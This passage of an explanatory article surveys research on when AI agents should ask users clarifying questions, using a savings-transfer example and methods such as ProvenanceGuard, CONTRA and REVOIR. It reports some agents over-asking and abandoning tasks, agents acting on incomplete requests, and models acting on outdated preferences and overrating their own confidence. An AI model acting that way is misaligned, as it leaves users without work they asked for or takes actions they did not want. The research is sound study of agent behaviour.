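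She and colleagues developed a fuller check called ProvenanceGuard, named after provenance analysis, the practice of tracing where a piece of data came from. It runs just before the agent takes an action that changes the outside world, so the agent can still search and read freely. A language model first checks whether the tool suits the agent's current step. It then checks whether the user's words or earlier results support each value. They don't have to state the value itself. For example, "two months of rent" and "monthly rent is $850" together support a payment of $1,700. Text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, doesn't need this support.

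Finally, the model checks whether the context supports more than one action. It doesn't see the agent's proposed action, because if it did, it might just produce a justification for it. If a user tells an agent to "handle" a request for money, both paying and declining fit, so ProvenanceGuard blocks the payment and the agent can ask the user.

She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with two simpler checks, using 11 language models. One check asked a model directly whether the action was misaligned, and the other told it to trace the evidence, all in a single prompt. On 148 runs in which an agent had acted wrongly, mostly on incomplete requests, the direct check missed 44.3%, the single prompt 14.7% and ProvenanceGuard 2.1%. So most of the improvement came from telling the model to look for evidence. On 62 faulty runs from an office benchmark with a wider mix of mistakes, the direct check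 missed 32.4%, the single prompt 20.9% and ProvenanceGuard 18.7%. On those runs, ProvenanceGuard did no better than the direct check with GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Splitting the work into stages also reduced interruptions. Among 326 office runs that had gone well, the direct check would have stopped 31.2%, the single prompt 36.8% and ProvenanceGuard 13.0%. On the 34 runs that two of the researchers had judged free of misalignment, ProvenanceGuard intervened slightly more often than the direct check (14.5% against 10.9%), but the sample is too small to tell whether the difference is real. ProvenanceGuard took roughly three seconds per case with a fast commercial model and cost about one cent, against a third of a cent for the direct check, which is a small expense when checking a $20,000 transfer.

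However, ProvenanceGuard relies on the agent's own plan, which weakens it in the savings case. If the agent has decided that its next step is to open the account with the highest rate, the one-year deposit is the only action that fits, and every value can be traced to the request or the bank's website. The check can also be too strict, because it rejects an action whenever another is equally well supported. It could block a transfer because two easy-access accounts have identical terms. It would work better with the test of whether the user would care about the difference.

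### Comparing interpretations

A gap in a request matters when different ways of filling it lead to different actions, so an agent can compare what it would do under several interpretations. Most research on this concerns programming, where the comparison can be exact. ClarifyGPT has a model write the requested program several times and runs all the versions on the same inputs. It asks the user a question if the outputs differ, and otherwise treats the request as clear.

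Agreement among a model's attempts is poor evidence that a request left nothing out. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave three models short Python tasks with flawed descriptions. A model's ten programs for a task all behaved alike on 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw. On 23% to 55% of the tasks, they all behaved alike and were wrong. One task asked for the maximum value in a list that mixed numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs all returned the largest number, but the intended answer was the largest integer.

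More attempts help a little. Richter and Papadakis calculate that an agent would need about 300 attempts per task to bring the chance of a further, unseen interpretation below 1%. No number of attempts will reveal an interpretation that the model never produces. For example, an agent might draft the savings transfer ten times and choose the one-year deposit every time because it has the best rate.

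Disagreement can also mislead, since two programs may differ only because one contains a bug. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why ClarifyGPT asks so many unnecessary questions.

The alternative is to name a possible gap first, and then write an interpretation for each way of filling it. Models can name gaps easily, but they may name too many. When Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, had a model review requirements for points that were left open, all 30 reviews found the gap Mitsui had planted, but the typical review listed seven points. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that models asked whether a requirement was ambiguous said yes too often, because they confused complicated requirements with unclear ones. An agent that asked about every gap a model named would exhaust its user.

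The list of possible gaps needs to be narrowed to those that would change the result. The prompt in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) lets a model give up to five interpretations, but only if they lead to meaningfully different answers. Mitsui has the model write two throwaway programs that differ only in how they fill a possible gap, then runs both to find an input that makes their outputs differ. This worked for 92.5% of the gaps deliberately put in the requests.

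Fang and colleagues combine several filters in a method they also call CONTRA:

1. The model lists candidate questions, each with two plausible answers.
2. It drops questions that don't concern what the program must do.
3. It drops questions that the request already answers, and must cite the words that answer them.
4. For each remaining question it writes three programs under each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs agree on it, which guards against stray bugs.
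5. It keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input.

The researchers tested CONTRA on programming tasks for which people had listed the questions that needed asking. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's questions that were on the list) with recall (the share of the list that the agent asked). Averaged over four models, CONTRA scored 41.2%, the best competing method 27.3% and ClarifyGPT 20.4%. CONTRA still asked only 38% of the questions it should have. With GPT-5-mini, precision fell from 36% to 26% when the researchers removed the step that checks whether the request already answers the question, and to 28% when they removed the comparison of programs. However, recall was higher without the comparison.

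An agent can plan the transfer twice, once assuming the user needs cash in April and once assuming they don't. If the two plans use different accounts, the question about April is worth keeping. The agent compares plans because it can't open two bank accounts to see how each turns out.

### Rating the request separately from the action

An agent can also report how sure it is. A single confidence score may be low because the task is difficult or because the request is incomplete, and only an incomplete request calls for a question to the user. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* therefore has the model give two ratings at every step. The model first rates its uncertainty about the request: 0 if the request settles everything relevant, 0.5 if it leaves open a choice on which the user probably has a preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. It then picks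 an action and rates its confidence that the action will help. If the first rating is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification, however confident it is in the action.

The paper tested this with five models on online shopping and simulated household chores. Half of the requests lacked a detail, as in "put a mug somewhere". Both baselines used a single confidence score, and one kept past scores in the agent's memory. F1 measures how well the agent's decisions to ask matched the requests that were incomplete. On the chores, F1 averaged 0.68 with separate ratings, 0.50 with a single score and memory of past scores, and 0.39 with a single score and no such memory. On shopping, the averages were 0.46, 0.21 and 0.18.

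The models differed widely around these averages. On shopping, GLM-4.7 scored 0.76, but GPT-5.1 scored 0.15 because it asked about only roughly one in ten of the incomplete requests. On the chores, DeepSeek-v3.2 asked too often. It caught 93% of the incomplete requests but also asked about many complete ones, and it finished only 23% of the tasks, compared with 54% under the simplest baseline. All five models are now some way behind the best, so the differences between them matter more than the exact figures.

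An agent's score can depend heavily on the threshold for asking. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 on the chores cut GPT-5.1's score from 0.64 to 0.07 but improved DeepSeek's from 0.72 to 0.88. A developer would have to tune the threshold for each model, and probably again after each update.

Self-rating also takes effort away from the task. Across all the tests, success fell slightly, from 28.6% with the simplest baseline to 27.0% with separate ratings. In some failed runs, the agent reasoned at length about whether the request was complete and then gave little thought to what to do. The models were also consistently overconfident in their actions, which is a reason to be wary of any method that relies on a model's self-reports. Self-rating needs the least computation of these methods because it adds no extra calls to the model, but before a step that is hard to undo, an agent should also check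 where the values it is using came from.

### Looking before asking

When an agent finds a gap that would change its action, it should check whether the answer is already somewhere it is allowed to look. If a request mentions "the attendance file" and the folder contains only one such file, the agent can identify it by listing the folder. The agent should ask the user only if the answer isn't in the request, a file, a record or a past conversation, or if what it finds there is too weak to act on.

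Past conversations are especially useful when people repeatedly leave out the same detail. In *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a programmer who asks to "normalize" some data, which can mean fitting the values into a fixed range or rescaling them by their average and spread. If the programmer meant the second in every earlier session, the assistant should do that without asking. Xu and colleagues propose that it ask only when the same user's history doesn't provide enough evidence. Real users change their minds, however, while each simulated user in their benchmark keeps the same habits across sessions.

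Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, studied what an assistant should do when a user's preferences might have changed. They distinguish preferences that are established, uncertain or revised. For example, a user's preference for savoury food is established when she states it, uncertain when she later mentions exploring the local bakeries, and revised when she says she has come to enjoy something sweet. People who compared replies in 500 dialogues favoured acting directly on an established preference 90.4% of the time. They favoured acting directly on an uncertain one 8.5% of the time, and most of their choices were spread almost evenly over asking, checking whether the preference still held, and offering options.

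Eight language models still acted on a remembered preference in 59% of their replies when the preference was uncertain and in 52% when the user had revised it. They seemed able to identify a better reply. Given four possible replies to a user with an uncertain preference, two of them suitable, they picked a suitable one 82% of the time, but they wrote a suitable one only 37% of the time. An agent that acted on uncertain or outdated preferences could do real harm if it had access to a bank account.

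Evidence from records is too weak to replace the user's word when it is old, when newer evidence contradicts it, or when it comes from a different situation, like the holiday fund the user once locked up. How strong the evidence must be also depends on the action it would justify. A tuition payment last April is enough reason to keep the $20,000 within reach for now, since little is lost if there is no bill this year. But the agent shouldn't lock the money up just because the statements show no bill, since the user may be planning to buy a car, which the statements wouldn't show.

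### Gaps that appear during the work

Some gaps, like the one about access to the cash, appear only after the agent has started. The agent might also find that the current account holds only $17,000, or that the bank's form has a question about what should happen when the deposit ends. HiL-Bench, a test of agents covered later, also found that gaps appear during the work.

*LHAW* records how far into a run the agent first uses each detail. In a sample payroll task, the agent first uses the name of the attendance file 15% of the way through. An agent that reviewed the request only at the start might not see why the name mattered until it had done work that the user's answer would change.

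An agent that plans before acting finds some of these gaps earlier. When *LHAW* had GPT-5.2 write a plan before starting the office tasks, the model asked questions in 80% of runs, compared with 73% for a standard agent. It didn't complete more tasks, so some of the extra questions were probably of little use.

An agent can't plan for terms it hasn't read, which is a good reason to repeat the check before every step with lasting effects. ProvenanceGuard and the separate ratings both work this way, but ProvenanceGuard's tests provide little evidence about long tasks, because the runs averaged about two steps and most of the faulty ones had gone wrong by the second.

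### The savings transfer, value by value

Suppose the agent plans to open the one-year deposit. It first writes down each value in the transfer and where that value came from.

| Parameter | Planned value | Source | Would another plausible value change the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $20,000 | The user | The user has settled it |
| Account to debit | Current account | The user, and the bank's list of accounts | Only if there are two current accounts |
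| Date | Today | Default | Barely, since a day's delay costs a day's interest |
| Receiving account | One-year deposit | The agent, which picked the best rate | Yes |
| When the deposit ends | Renew | The bank's default | Not now, if the user can change it later |
| When the user needs the cash (not on the form) | Not for a year | Nobody | Yes |

The agent can look up the account to debit and mention the renewal setting in its report. The receiving account is the problem, because the user's words fit the easy-access account just as well as the deposit the agent chose. That choice rests on an assumption about the user that appears in no field of the form, so an agent that traced only the fields would miss it. To find it, the agent has to ask, for each value it chose itself, what must be true of the user for that value to suit them. For example, a deposit with a withdrawal penalty suits someone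 who can leave the money alone for a year.

Next, the agent plans the transfer under both answers. The two plans use different accounts, so the missing information matters, and the agent searches the calendar and the statements for it. Suppose it finds a $6,000 tuition payment from last April. It still doesn't know whether there will be another, but it now has a third possible plan: keep $6,000 accessible and put $14,000 in the deposit. The amount, which the user seemed to have settled, therefore also depends on the answer.

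## Calculating whether a question is worth asking

An answer that would change what the agent does may still not be worth the user's time. If the two accounts differed by fifty cents a year, the agent should just pick one. The agent can estimate how much better things would turn out for the user if it heard the answer first than if it acted now. If that improvement outweighs the trouble of asking, it should ask.

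That difference is the value of information, an idea Ronald Howard set out in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Raiffa and Schlaifer had applied similar reasoning to the economics of sampling in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), where a typical problem is whether to inspect more items from a batch before buying it. Asking a user a question is like inspecting another item, because it takes time and may change the decision.

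### The savings request in numbers

Suppose the fixed deposit earns $200 more than the easy-access account if the user leaves the money alone for a year. If the user needs the cash, the deposit leaves them $600 worse off than easy access would have. Easy access is the point of comparison, so it scores 0 either way. From last April's tuition payment and whatever else it has found, the agent puts the chance that the user will need the cash at 20%. (The plan to split the money between the accounts comes in later.)

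If the agent acts now, the deposit has an expected value (an average weighted by probability) of 0.8 × $200 − 0.2 × $600 = $40. Easy access is worth $0, so the agent should open the deposit.

If the agent asks first and the user's answer is accurate, there is an 80% chance that the agent opens the deposit and the user gains $200. Otherwise the agent uses easy access and the gain is $0. The expected value of asking is 0.8 × $200 = $160, compared with $40 without asking, so the answer is worth $160 − $40 = $120. If the interruption, the user's time and the delay together cost $5, asking leaves the user $115 better off on average.

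The agent would have opened the deposit without asking, so the user's answer helps only by preventing a mistake. We can therefore calculate its value more quickly by multiplying the chance of the mistake by its cost: 0.2 × $600 = $120.

### The general rule

The same calculation works for any number of actions and possible answers. It needs these symbols:

- *s* is the user's situation, which the agent doesn't know. Here it is whether the user will need the cash.
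- P(*s*) is the probability the agent gives to that situation.
- *a* is an action, and U(*a*, *s*) is its value to the user in situation *s*.
- *r* is a possible reply to the question, and P(*r*) is the probability that the agent will hear it.
- P(*s* | *r*) is the probability of the situation once the agent has heard the reply.
- *c* is the cost of asking.

The value of acting now is

V(now) = maxₐ Σₛ P(*s*) U(*a*, *s*)

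Here Σₛ means adding up over every situation, and maxₐ means choosing the action for which the total is largest. The value of acting after the reply, before subtracting the cost, is

V(ask) = Σᵣ P(*r*) maxₐ Σₛ P(*s* | *r*) U(*a*, *s*)

The agent should ask if V(ask) − *c* > V(now), where V(ask) is the expected value of acting after the user replies, V(now) is the expected value of acting immediately, and *c* is the penalty for asking. V(now) is calculated by choosing the single action that does best on average across all the situations the agent might be in, while V(ask) lets the agent choose a different action for each reply.

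The agent gets P(*s* | *r*) from Bayes' rule, P(*s* | *r*) = P(*r* | *s*) P(*s*) / P(*r*), where P(*r* | *s*) is the chance that a user in situation *s* would give reply *r*. The agent therefore needs a model of how users answer as well as a guess about what they need.

### Why free information cannot lower expected value

The best action before asking is *a\**. The agent can still take *a\** whatever the user replies, so after each reply the best action is worth at least as much as *a\**. Averaged over the replies, the probabilities after asking equal the probabilities before (Σᵣ P(*r*) P(*s* | *r*) = P(*s*)), so the average value of *a\** is V(now). V(ask) therefore can't be smaller than V(now).

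In the savings case, an agent that asks but opens the deposit regardless of the answer still gets $40. It does better only if it switches to easy access when the user says they need the cash. If no reply would make the agent switch, the answer is worth nothing. The Canadian advisers who put clients with different answers into similar portfolios were collecting answers of this kind.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give a version of this proof, limited to questions that change only what the agent knows. The available actions must stay the same, so the result may fail if the bank withdraws its one-year rate while the agent waits for a reply. The value of each action must also stay the same, but a question such as "Are you sure you could cope without this money?" might make the user anxious about a deposit they would otherwise have been happy with.

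The agent must also judge correctly how reliable the answers are. If a distracted user replied at random and the agent believed every reply, it would open the deposit half the time, and the expected value would fall from $40 to $20. The proof holds even if replies are false, as long as the agent knows how often that happens.

A language model can't compare every possible action, so it usually drafts a few and picks one. It may therefore miss the best plan even after a helpful answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that asking still raises expected value if the answer is worth more than the expected loss from missing that plan. In the savings case, the best and worst outcomes differ by $800. If a single draft has a 10% chance of missing the best plan, the expected loss is at most $80, which is less than the $120 the answer is worth. If the agent makes two independent drafts and picks the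 better one, the chance of missing the best plan falls to 1% and the expected loss is at most $8.

### Unreliable answers, cheap mistakes and hedges

Users can be wrong about their own plans. Suppose the user's answer is right 90% of the time, whether or not they will need the cash. They then say they won't need it in 74% of cases (72% correctly and 2% wrongly), and the agent opens the deposit. Those cases contribute 0.72 × $200 − 0.02 × $600 = $132. In the other 26%, the deposit would contribute 0.08 × $200 − 0.18 × $600 = −$92, so the agent uses easy access and scores 0. Without asking, the agent would expect to gain $40, so the answer is worth $132 − $40 = $92, still far more than the $5 it costs.

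Whether the agent can undo its action matters much more. Suppose the bank lets the user withdraw the deposit early, and a wrong choice costs only $10 in total. Acting without asking is then worth 0.8 × $200 − 0.2 × $10 = $158. Acting on a true answer is still worth $160, so the answer is worth only $2. The agent should open the deposit without asking and tell the user how to reverse it.

The agent could also split the money and put only $14,000 in the deposit. If tuition is the only thing the user might need cash for, this plan earns 70% of $200 in both situations, so acting now is worth $140. A true answer raises that to 0.8 × $200 + 0.2 × $140 = $188, so the answer is worth $48. The agent should still ask, but the option to split the money has cut the value of asking by more than half. An agent that considers only the extreme options will overestimate the value of its questions.

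### Why uncertainty is a poor guide to value

Many systems use a simpler rule and ask whenever they are uncertain enough. They usually measure uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σₛ P(*s*) log₂ P(*s*), in bits. With two possible situations, entropy is 0 when the agent is sure and peaks at 1 when both are equally likely. A question's information gain is how much the answer is expected to reduce entropy. A true answer about the cash removes all the uncertainty, so here the information gain equals the entropy.

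The table returns to the original choice between two accounts and varies the chance that the user will need the cash.

| Chance of need | Uncertainty (bits) | Value of acting now | Value after a true answer | The answer is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | $160 | $190 | $30 |
| 20% | 0.72 | $40 | $160 | $120 |
| 25% | 0.81 | $0 | $150 | $150 |
| 50% | 1.00 | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| 80% | 0.72 | $0 | $40 | $40 |
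| 95% | 0.29 | $0 | $10 | $10 |

The answer is worth most at 25%, because the deposit and easy access then have the same expected value. Above 25%, the agent would choose easy access without asking, so the answer helps only if it shows that the deposit would earn the user the extra $200.

An agent that asked only when its uncertainty exceeded 0.9 bits would ask at 50%, where the answer is worth $100, but not at 25%, where it is worth $150. With a lower threshold, the agent would ask in both cases, but it would still treat 20% and 80% the same because their uncertainty is identical, even though the answer is worth three times as much at 20%.

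Choosing questions by information gain can also favour irrelevant ones. If the agent thinks the user is equally likely to be saving for a car or a new kitchen, asking which would gain a full bit. But if the user will pay for it next spring, the money has to be in the easy-access account either way. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that maximising information gain is a special case of their method, in which the agent is rewarded for its own certainty and not for the user's outcome.

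In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), a cooking robot asks questions when its uncertainty passes a threshold. It watches a person cook, lists the dishes they might be making, and calculates its entropy over those dishes. If the entropy exceeds the penalty for interrupting multiplied by the logarithm of the number of dishes, it asks a question such as "Do you want red or white sauce?" That logarithm is the highest entropy possible, so the robot asks when its uncertainty is a large enough share of the maximum. The rule ignores how much harm a mistake would do. This may matter little in a kitchen, where most mistakes are about equally serious, but the rule would work badly for an agent that both chooses fonts and moves $20,000.

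### Informative questions in Battleship

Information gain also matters little if the agent can't use what it learns. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) studied this with a version of Battleship. A "captain" tries to sink ships hidden on an 8 × 8 grid, and on each turn either fires at a square or asks a yes-or-no question of a partner who can see the whole board. The captain has at most 15 questions and 40 shots. The researchers recorded 126 games between people and then had language models play as captain.

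In one of their methods, the model writes up to ten candidate questions and the program picks the one with the highest information gain. The program calculates the gain by checking each question against a sample of boards that fit what the captain knows so far. The best questions have about an even chance of a "yes". With this method, the share of questions that could reveal nothing new fell from 18.5% to 0.2% for a small model, Llama-4-Scout, and from 14.6% to 1.2% for GPT-4o.

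Yet the two models' targeting scores rose by only 0.021 to 0.026, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards hitting ships without wasting shots. Grand and colleagues suggest that the weaker models couldn't turn the answers into accurate shots.

The researchers also had the program choose the shots, by firing at the square most likely to contain a ship, and decide when to ask. It asked only if 0.95 times the expected chance of a hit after the answer exceeded the best chance of a hit now. If the best chance now was 50%, the expected chance after the answer had to be above about 52.6%. Llama-4-Scout scored 0.367 without any of these aids and 0.764 with all of them, while GPT-4o scored 0.450 and 0.782. With all the aids, both models beat the human players in more than 80% of comparisons on the same boards.

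GPT-5, which started out much stronger, gained little from better questions or shots. These models are all old now, and a current one may do such calculations unaided. The result still applies to any agent that asks good questions and then misuses the answers. Battleship also makes the calculation unusually easy, because a program can list possible boards and check them exactly, while nobody can list a saver's possible plans that way.

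### From medical decisions to language models

Early research on preference elicitation studied people whose preferences were hard to state and mattered a great deal. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) considers pregnant women deciding whether to be tested for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. Both tests carry a risk of miscarriage, and the earlier, more accurate one carries the higher risk. Doctors often recommended testing to every woman over 35, but the best choice depended heavily on how each woman felt about the possible outcomes.

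The model had 108 outcomes, too many to ask about one by one. Chajewska and colleagues used the preferences of 51 women from an earlier study to estimate how likely a new patient was to hold various preferences. Their program then asked the question with the highest value of information, updated its estimate and repeated. It stopped when the patient's expected loss from following its current recommendation instead of the best one for her fell below a set limit.

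Each question offered a choice between one outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The program skipped questions whose answers could not change the recommendation. In tests on recorded preferences it had not learned from, it needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions with a loose limit, depending on the mother's age, and 5.9 to 9.0 with a strict one. It usually overestimated the remaining loss, so it rarely stopped too soon. But the data came from only 51 women, and the program took its answers from their records, whereas a live patient might contradict herself.

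This program evaluated each question on its own. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) showed how evaluating questions separately can fail. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of a series of decisions made with incomplete information about the situation.) In the paper's example, a user likes one of six pairs of outcomes, but the program hasn't been told which. It can act on a guess about the pair, or choose a safe option worth about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

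The most useful answer to a single question leaves two pairs possible. Guessing one of them is then worth about 0.73, still less than the safe option, so a program that looks only one question ahead calculates no benefit from asking. But a second answer could identify the pair and raise the value to about 0.95. Each question subtracts only 0.02, so the program should ask several.

An agent handling savings could make the same mistake. It could settle its choice of account by learning both whether the user has a large bill this year and whether that bill is due before or after the deposit ends. Learning only that there is a bill may not change the choice, and the date is no use if there is no bill.

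Boutilier calculated the value of whole sequences of questions in advance, so the program could respond quickly during the conversation. The calculation had to be approximate, and the program sometimes asked nonsensical questions or got stuck in loops. It also needed a fixed list of outcomes and questions, which a general-purpose agent doesn't have.

Language models don't need a fixed list, because they can write possible wishes, questions and replies in ordinary words. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) starts from essentially the same formula as Chajewska and colleagues and uses it to train a model that asks about a picture before generating it. In a study with 76 people, the trained model helped participants match a reference image more closely with fewer questions. The study is useful because most research on clarifying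 questions relies on simulated users.

### When the agent has no probabilities it can trust

All these methods need probabilities, but some researchers on preference elicitation do without them. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, by Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, describes a program that works only from a range of possible preferences, which it narrows as the user answers questions. The program is designed to limit regret, which is the difference between the result of an action and the best result the user could have had in the same situation.

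If the agent opens the deposit and the user needs the cash, the regret is $600. If it chooses easy access and the user doesn't need the cash, the regret is $200. The minimax-regret rule is to pick the action with the smallest maximum regret, so the agent should choose easy access. The expected-value rule favoured the deposit, given a 20% chance that the user would need the cash.

Wang and Boutilier apply the same idea to questions, comparing ways to choose the ones that reduce the largest possible regret fastest. A true answer about the cash would reduce that regret from $200 to $0. Similarly, a broker whose client refuses to answer a question recommends only products that would be suitable whatever the answer is.

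Minimax regret suits an agent that is dealing with a new user and could do serious harm. Its weakness is that it gives a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one. If the chance of needing the cash were one in a thousand, the answer would be worth only 60 cents on average, but the agent would still choose easy access and calculate that asking could remove $200 of regret, so it would ask far too often. The agent also has to decide which situations count as possible, and it still needs estimates of the $200 and $600 losses.

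### REVOIR: estimating the value of a question in words

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR (September 2026) to apply the value-of-information rule to language-model agents. The model itself estimates everything in the formula except the cost of asking, which the user can set, and it needs no extra training. On each turn, REVOIR works as follows:

1. The model writes several guesses about what the user wants. In the savings case, one might be "wants the best return on money they won't touch" and another "wants more interest but has tuition to pay in April".
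2. It scores each guess for how well it fits the conversation so far. REVOIR turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them as probabilities.
3. The model drafts an action and scores how well it would serve the user under each guess. The weighted average, less any cost, is the value of acting now.
4. It writes several candidate questions. For each one, it simulates the reply of a user who matches each guess.
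5. After each simulated reply, it revises the guesses, drafts a new action and scores it. The average of these scores, less the cost of reading the question and writing the reply, is the value of asking.
6. If the best question is worth more than acting now, REVOIR asks it, and starts again when the real reply arrives. Otherwise it acts.

If the user can correct the agent afterwards, REVOIR adds the expected benefit of a correction to the value of acting. It treats a correction as more likely when no single guess about what the user wants has much weight.

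The first test of REVOIR used questions with several possible meanings, such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has been filmed more than once. A simulated user had the intended meaning, and another model graded the final answer from 0 to 1. REVOIR used five guesses and five candidate questions at a time.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 0.495 when it answered without asking questions. With REVOIR, it scored 0.537 with an average of 1.9 questions, and 0.553 with 5.6 when the researchers allowed longer messages. A version that maximised information gain asked up to nine questions but never scored above 0.540. ReAct, a standard method in which the model reasons in words before each step, scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions. The scores are close together partly because even a model that was shown the right answer and rephrased it scored only 0.619.

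Running ReAct 20 times at each step and taking a majority vote scored 0.564, higher than REVOIR, but it used more than three times as much text as even the longest-running version of REVOIR. REVOIR got a similar result while asking fewer questions. After subtracting more than 0.008 points for each question, REVOIR scored higher than every alternative tested.

REVOIR asked fewer questions when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, as it should, because a mistake then does less harm. With the largest message limit, it asked 2.6 questions instead of 5.6 and received 1.3 corrections. The information-gain version still asked 8.5 questions and received 1.7 corrections.

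When allowed to reason, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often listed answers for several possible meanings of a question. This beat every method that asked questions, though the grading did not penalise long answers. Covering every meaning is often sensible when the user wants information, but an agent can't act on two meanings that conflict, for example by putting the same $20,000 in two accounts.

**Household tasks.** The second test had an agent cook in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The researchers used a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, and measured the share of preferences that the result satisfied. These are the results for users whose preferences the systems had not seen before:

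| Method | Preferences satisfied | Average questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Model trained to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| REVOIR | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, shown other users' preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Model told this user's preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

Two questions from REVOIR were about as useful as 22 from the agent that always asked. REVOIR did better still when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. More answers can't hurt an ideal agent, so the agent that always asked must have asked poor questions or used the answers poorly.

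REVOIR's success seems to depend at least as much on how it represents what the user might want as on how it calculates the value of asking. The results in the table come from a version that kept a separate probability for each preference. A version that used the same rule for deciding when to ask, but guessed at complete sets of preferences, satisfied only 33.0% to 36.4% without examples, no better than ReAct.

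### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether a model that reasons for longer can work out the value of a question by itself. They ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to very high. Above the low setting, the model asked for very few clarifications. Its answers improved only slightly, and not steadily. Other reasoning models followed a similar pattern.

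Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the models use the extra effort to compose a better answer, not to consider whether they have understood the question. If so, an agent could reason at length about which one-year deposit has the best terms and never consider whether the user can lock the money up. Telling the model to compare asking with acting, as REVOIR does, may work better than giving it more time. But these were small or inexpensive models answering factual questions, and the largest current models may behave differently.

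### What REVOIR leaves out

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can act because no single answer would help, which is the mistake in Boutilier's example. In the household test, it also had to ask all its questions before it started to cook. An agent that discovers the withdrawal penalty halfway through a task needs to be able to ask then.

Both tests used simulated users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people check some of the conversations about ambiguous questions, and they agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases about whether an answer was satisfactory. But they rejected only eight of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. Real users may be easier to satisfy, which would make asking less valuable than the tests suggest.

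The researchers also tried a simulated user who answered a fifth of the clarifying questions with something like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still performed well, even though it wasn't told to expect such replies. Real users may also misunderstand a question, or give a confident answer that is wrong.

The tests penalised questions very lightly. The first penalised a message only if it exceeded a word limit, so a tenth short question added no penalty. The second deducted 0.0005 per question on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1. The tests therefore show that REVOIR can often detect when another answer would add little, but they don't show how well it would balance a valuable answer against a busy person's patience. REVOIR also takes more computation than ReAct. With Llama-3.1-8B, even the version that used the least computation processed about four times as much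 text.

### The objection that the numbers are invented

The main objection to using the value of information is that a calculation based on guesses can look more rigorous than it is. Nobody measured the 20% chance that the user will need the cash, and the $5 cost of an interruption is also a guess. The objection applies strongly to language models, which are often overconfident.

One reply is that the agent often doesn't need accurate numbers, because it can try a range of plausible ones and see whether the decision changes. If a question costs $5, the agent should ask about the cash whenever the chance that it will be needed is between about 1% and 97%. If the chance is 20%, the agent should ask as long as a mistake would cost more than $25. This works well for large, irreversible steps and for trivial ones, but less well in between, where a small change in the numbers can change the decision.

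Underestimating a risk can cost more than overestimating it. If the real chance is 20% but the agent believes it is 0.5%, it values the answer at $3 and doesn't ask, which costs the user $115 on average. If it believes in a risk that doesn't exist, it wastes $5 on a needless question. So when the agent is unsure of its numbers and can't undo the step, it should lean towards asking. It can't do this for every step, though, because 23 needless questions would also cost $115.

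Another reply is that an agent makes this trade-off even if it never puts numbers on it. An agent that never asks is acting as if no answer were worth the interruption, and one with a fixed uncertainty threshold is acting as if all mistakes were equally bad. That is true, but it doesn't make the explicit numbers correct. Their advantage is that people can check and change them. A user could tell the agent that interruptions are especially disruptive during working hours, and a developer could compare the predicted chance that savers would need cash with how often they actually withdrew it. Chajewska and colleagues started from real patients' preferences for the same reason.

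The scale an agent uses to score its actions can also distort the result. In the first test, REVOIR's model scored each action from 0 to 10 for how well it fitted a guess about the user's intent. On that scale, a badly chosen deposit can't score below 0, whether the mistake costs $600 or $6,000. An agent that handles money should estimate losses in money where it can. Some losses, such as the embarrassment of sending an angry email to the wrong person, have no obvious dollar value. For these, a developer may do better to make the agent always ask before certain actions than to have it calculate whether to ask.

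The objection is strongest when the agent has left out a possibility. If none of REVOIR's guesses includes a user who needs the cash, every simulated reply leads to the same deposit, and the calculated value of asking is zero. Trying a range of probabilities doesn't help, because the agent has no probability to vary for a user it left out. Minimax regret has the same problem, since it covers only the situations the agent has listed.

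## Why uncertainty about the user's goal is a reason to defer

The value-of-information rule covers only the user's answers to questions, but an agent can also learn from the user's instructions, corrections, interruptions and silence. An assistance game models all of these interactions. In it, the human and the agent share a goal that only the human knows at the start. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR on this model. The model also explains why an agent that is unsure of the goal has a reason to let the human decide.

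### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard version. (Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone wants from what they do.) The game has these parts:

- *S* is the set of states the world can be in, such as the balance of each account.
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the machine.
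- *T* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- θ is the goal parameter, which only the human sees. It might record that the user needs cash in April.
- *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) is the reward, and both players receive the same one.
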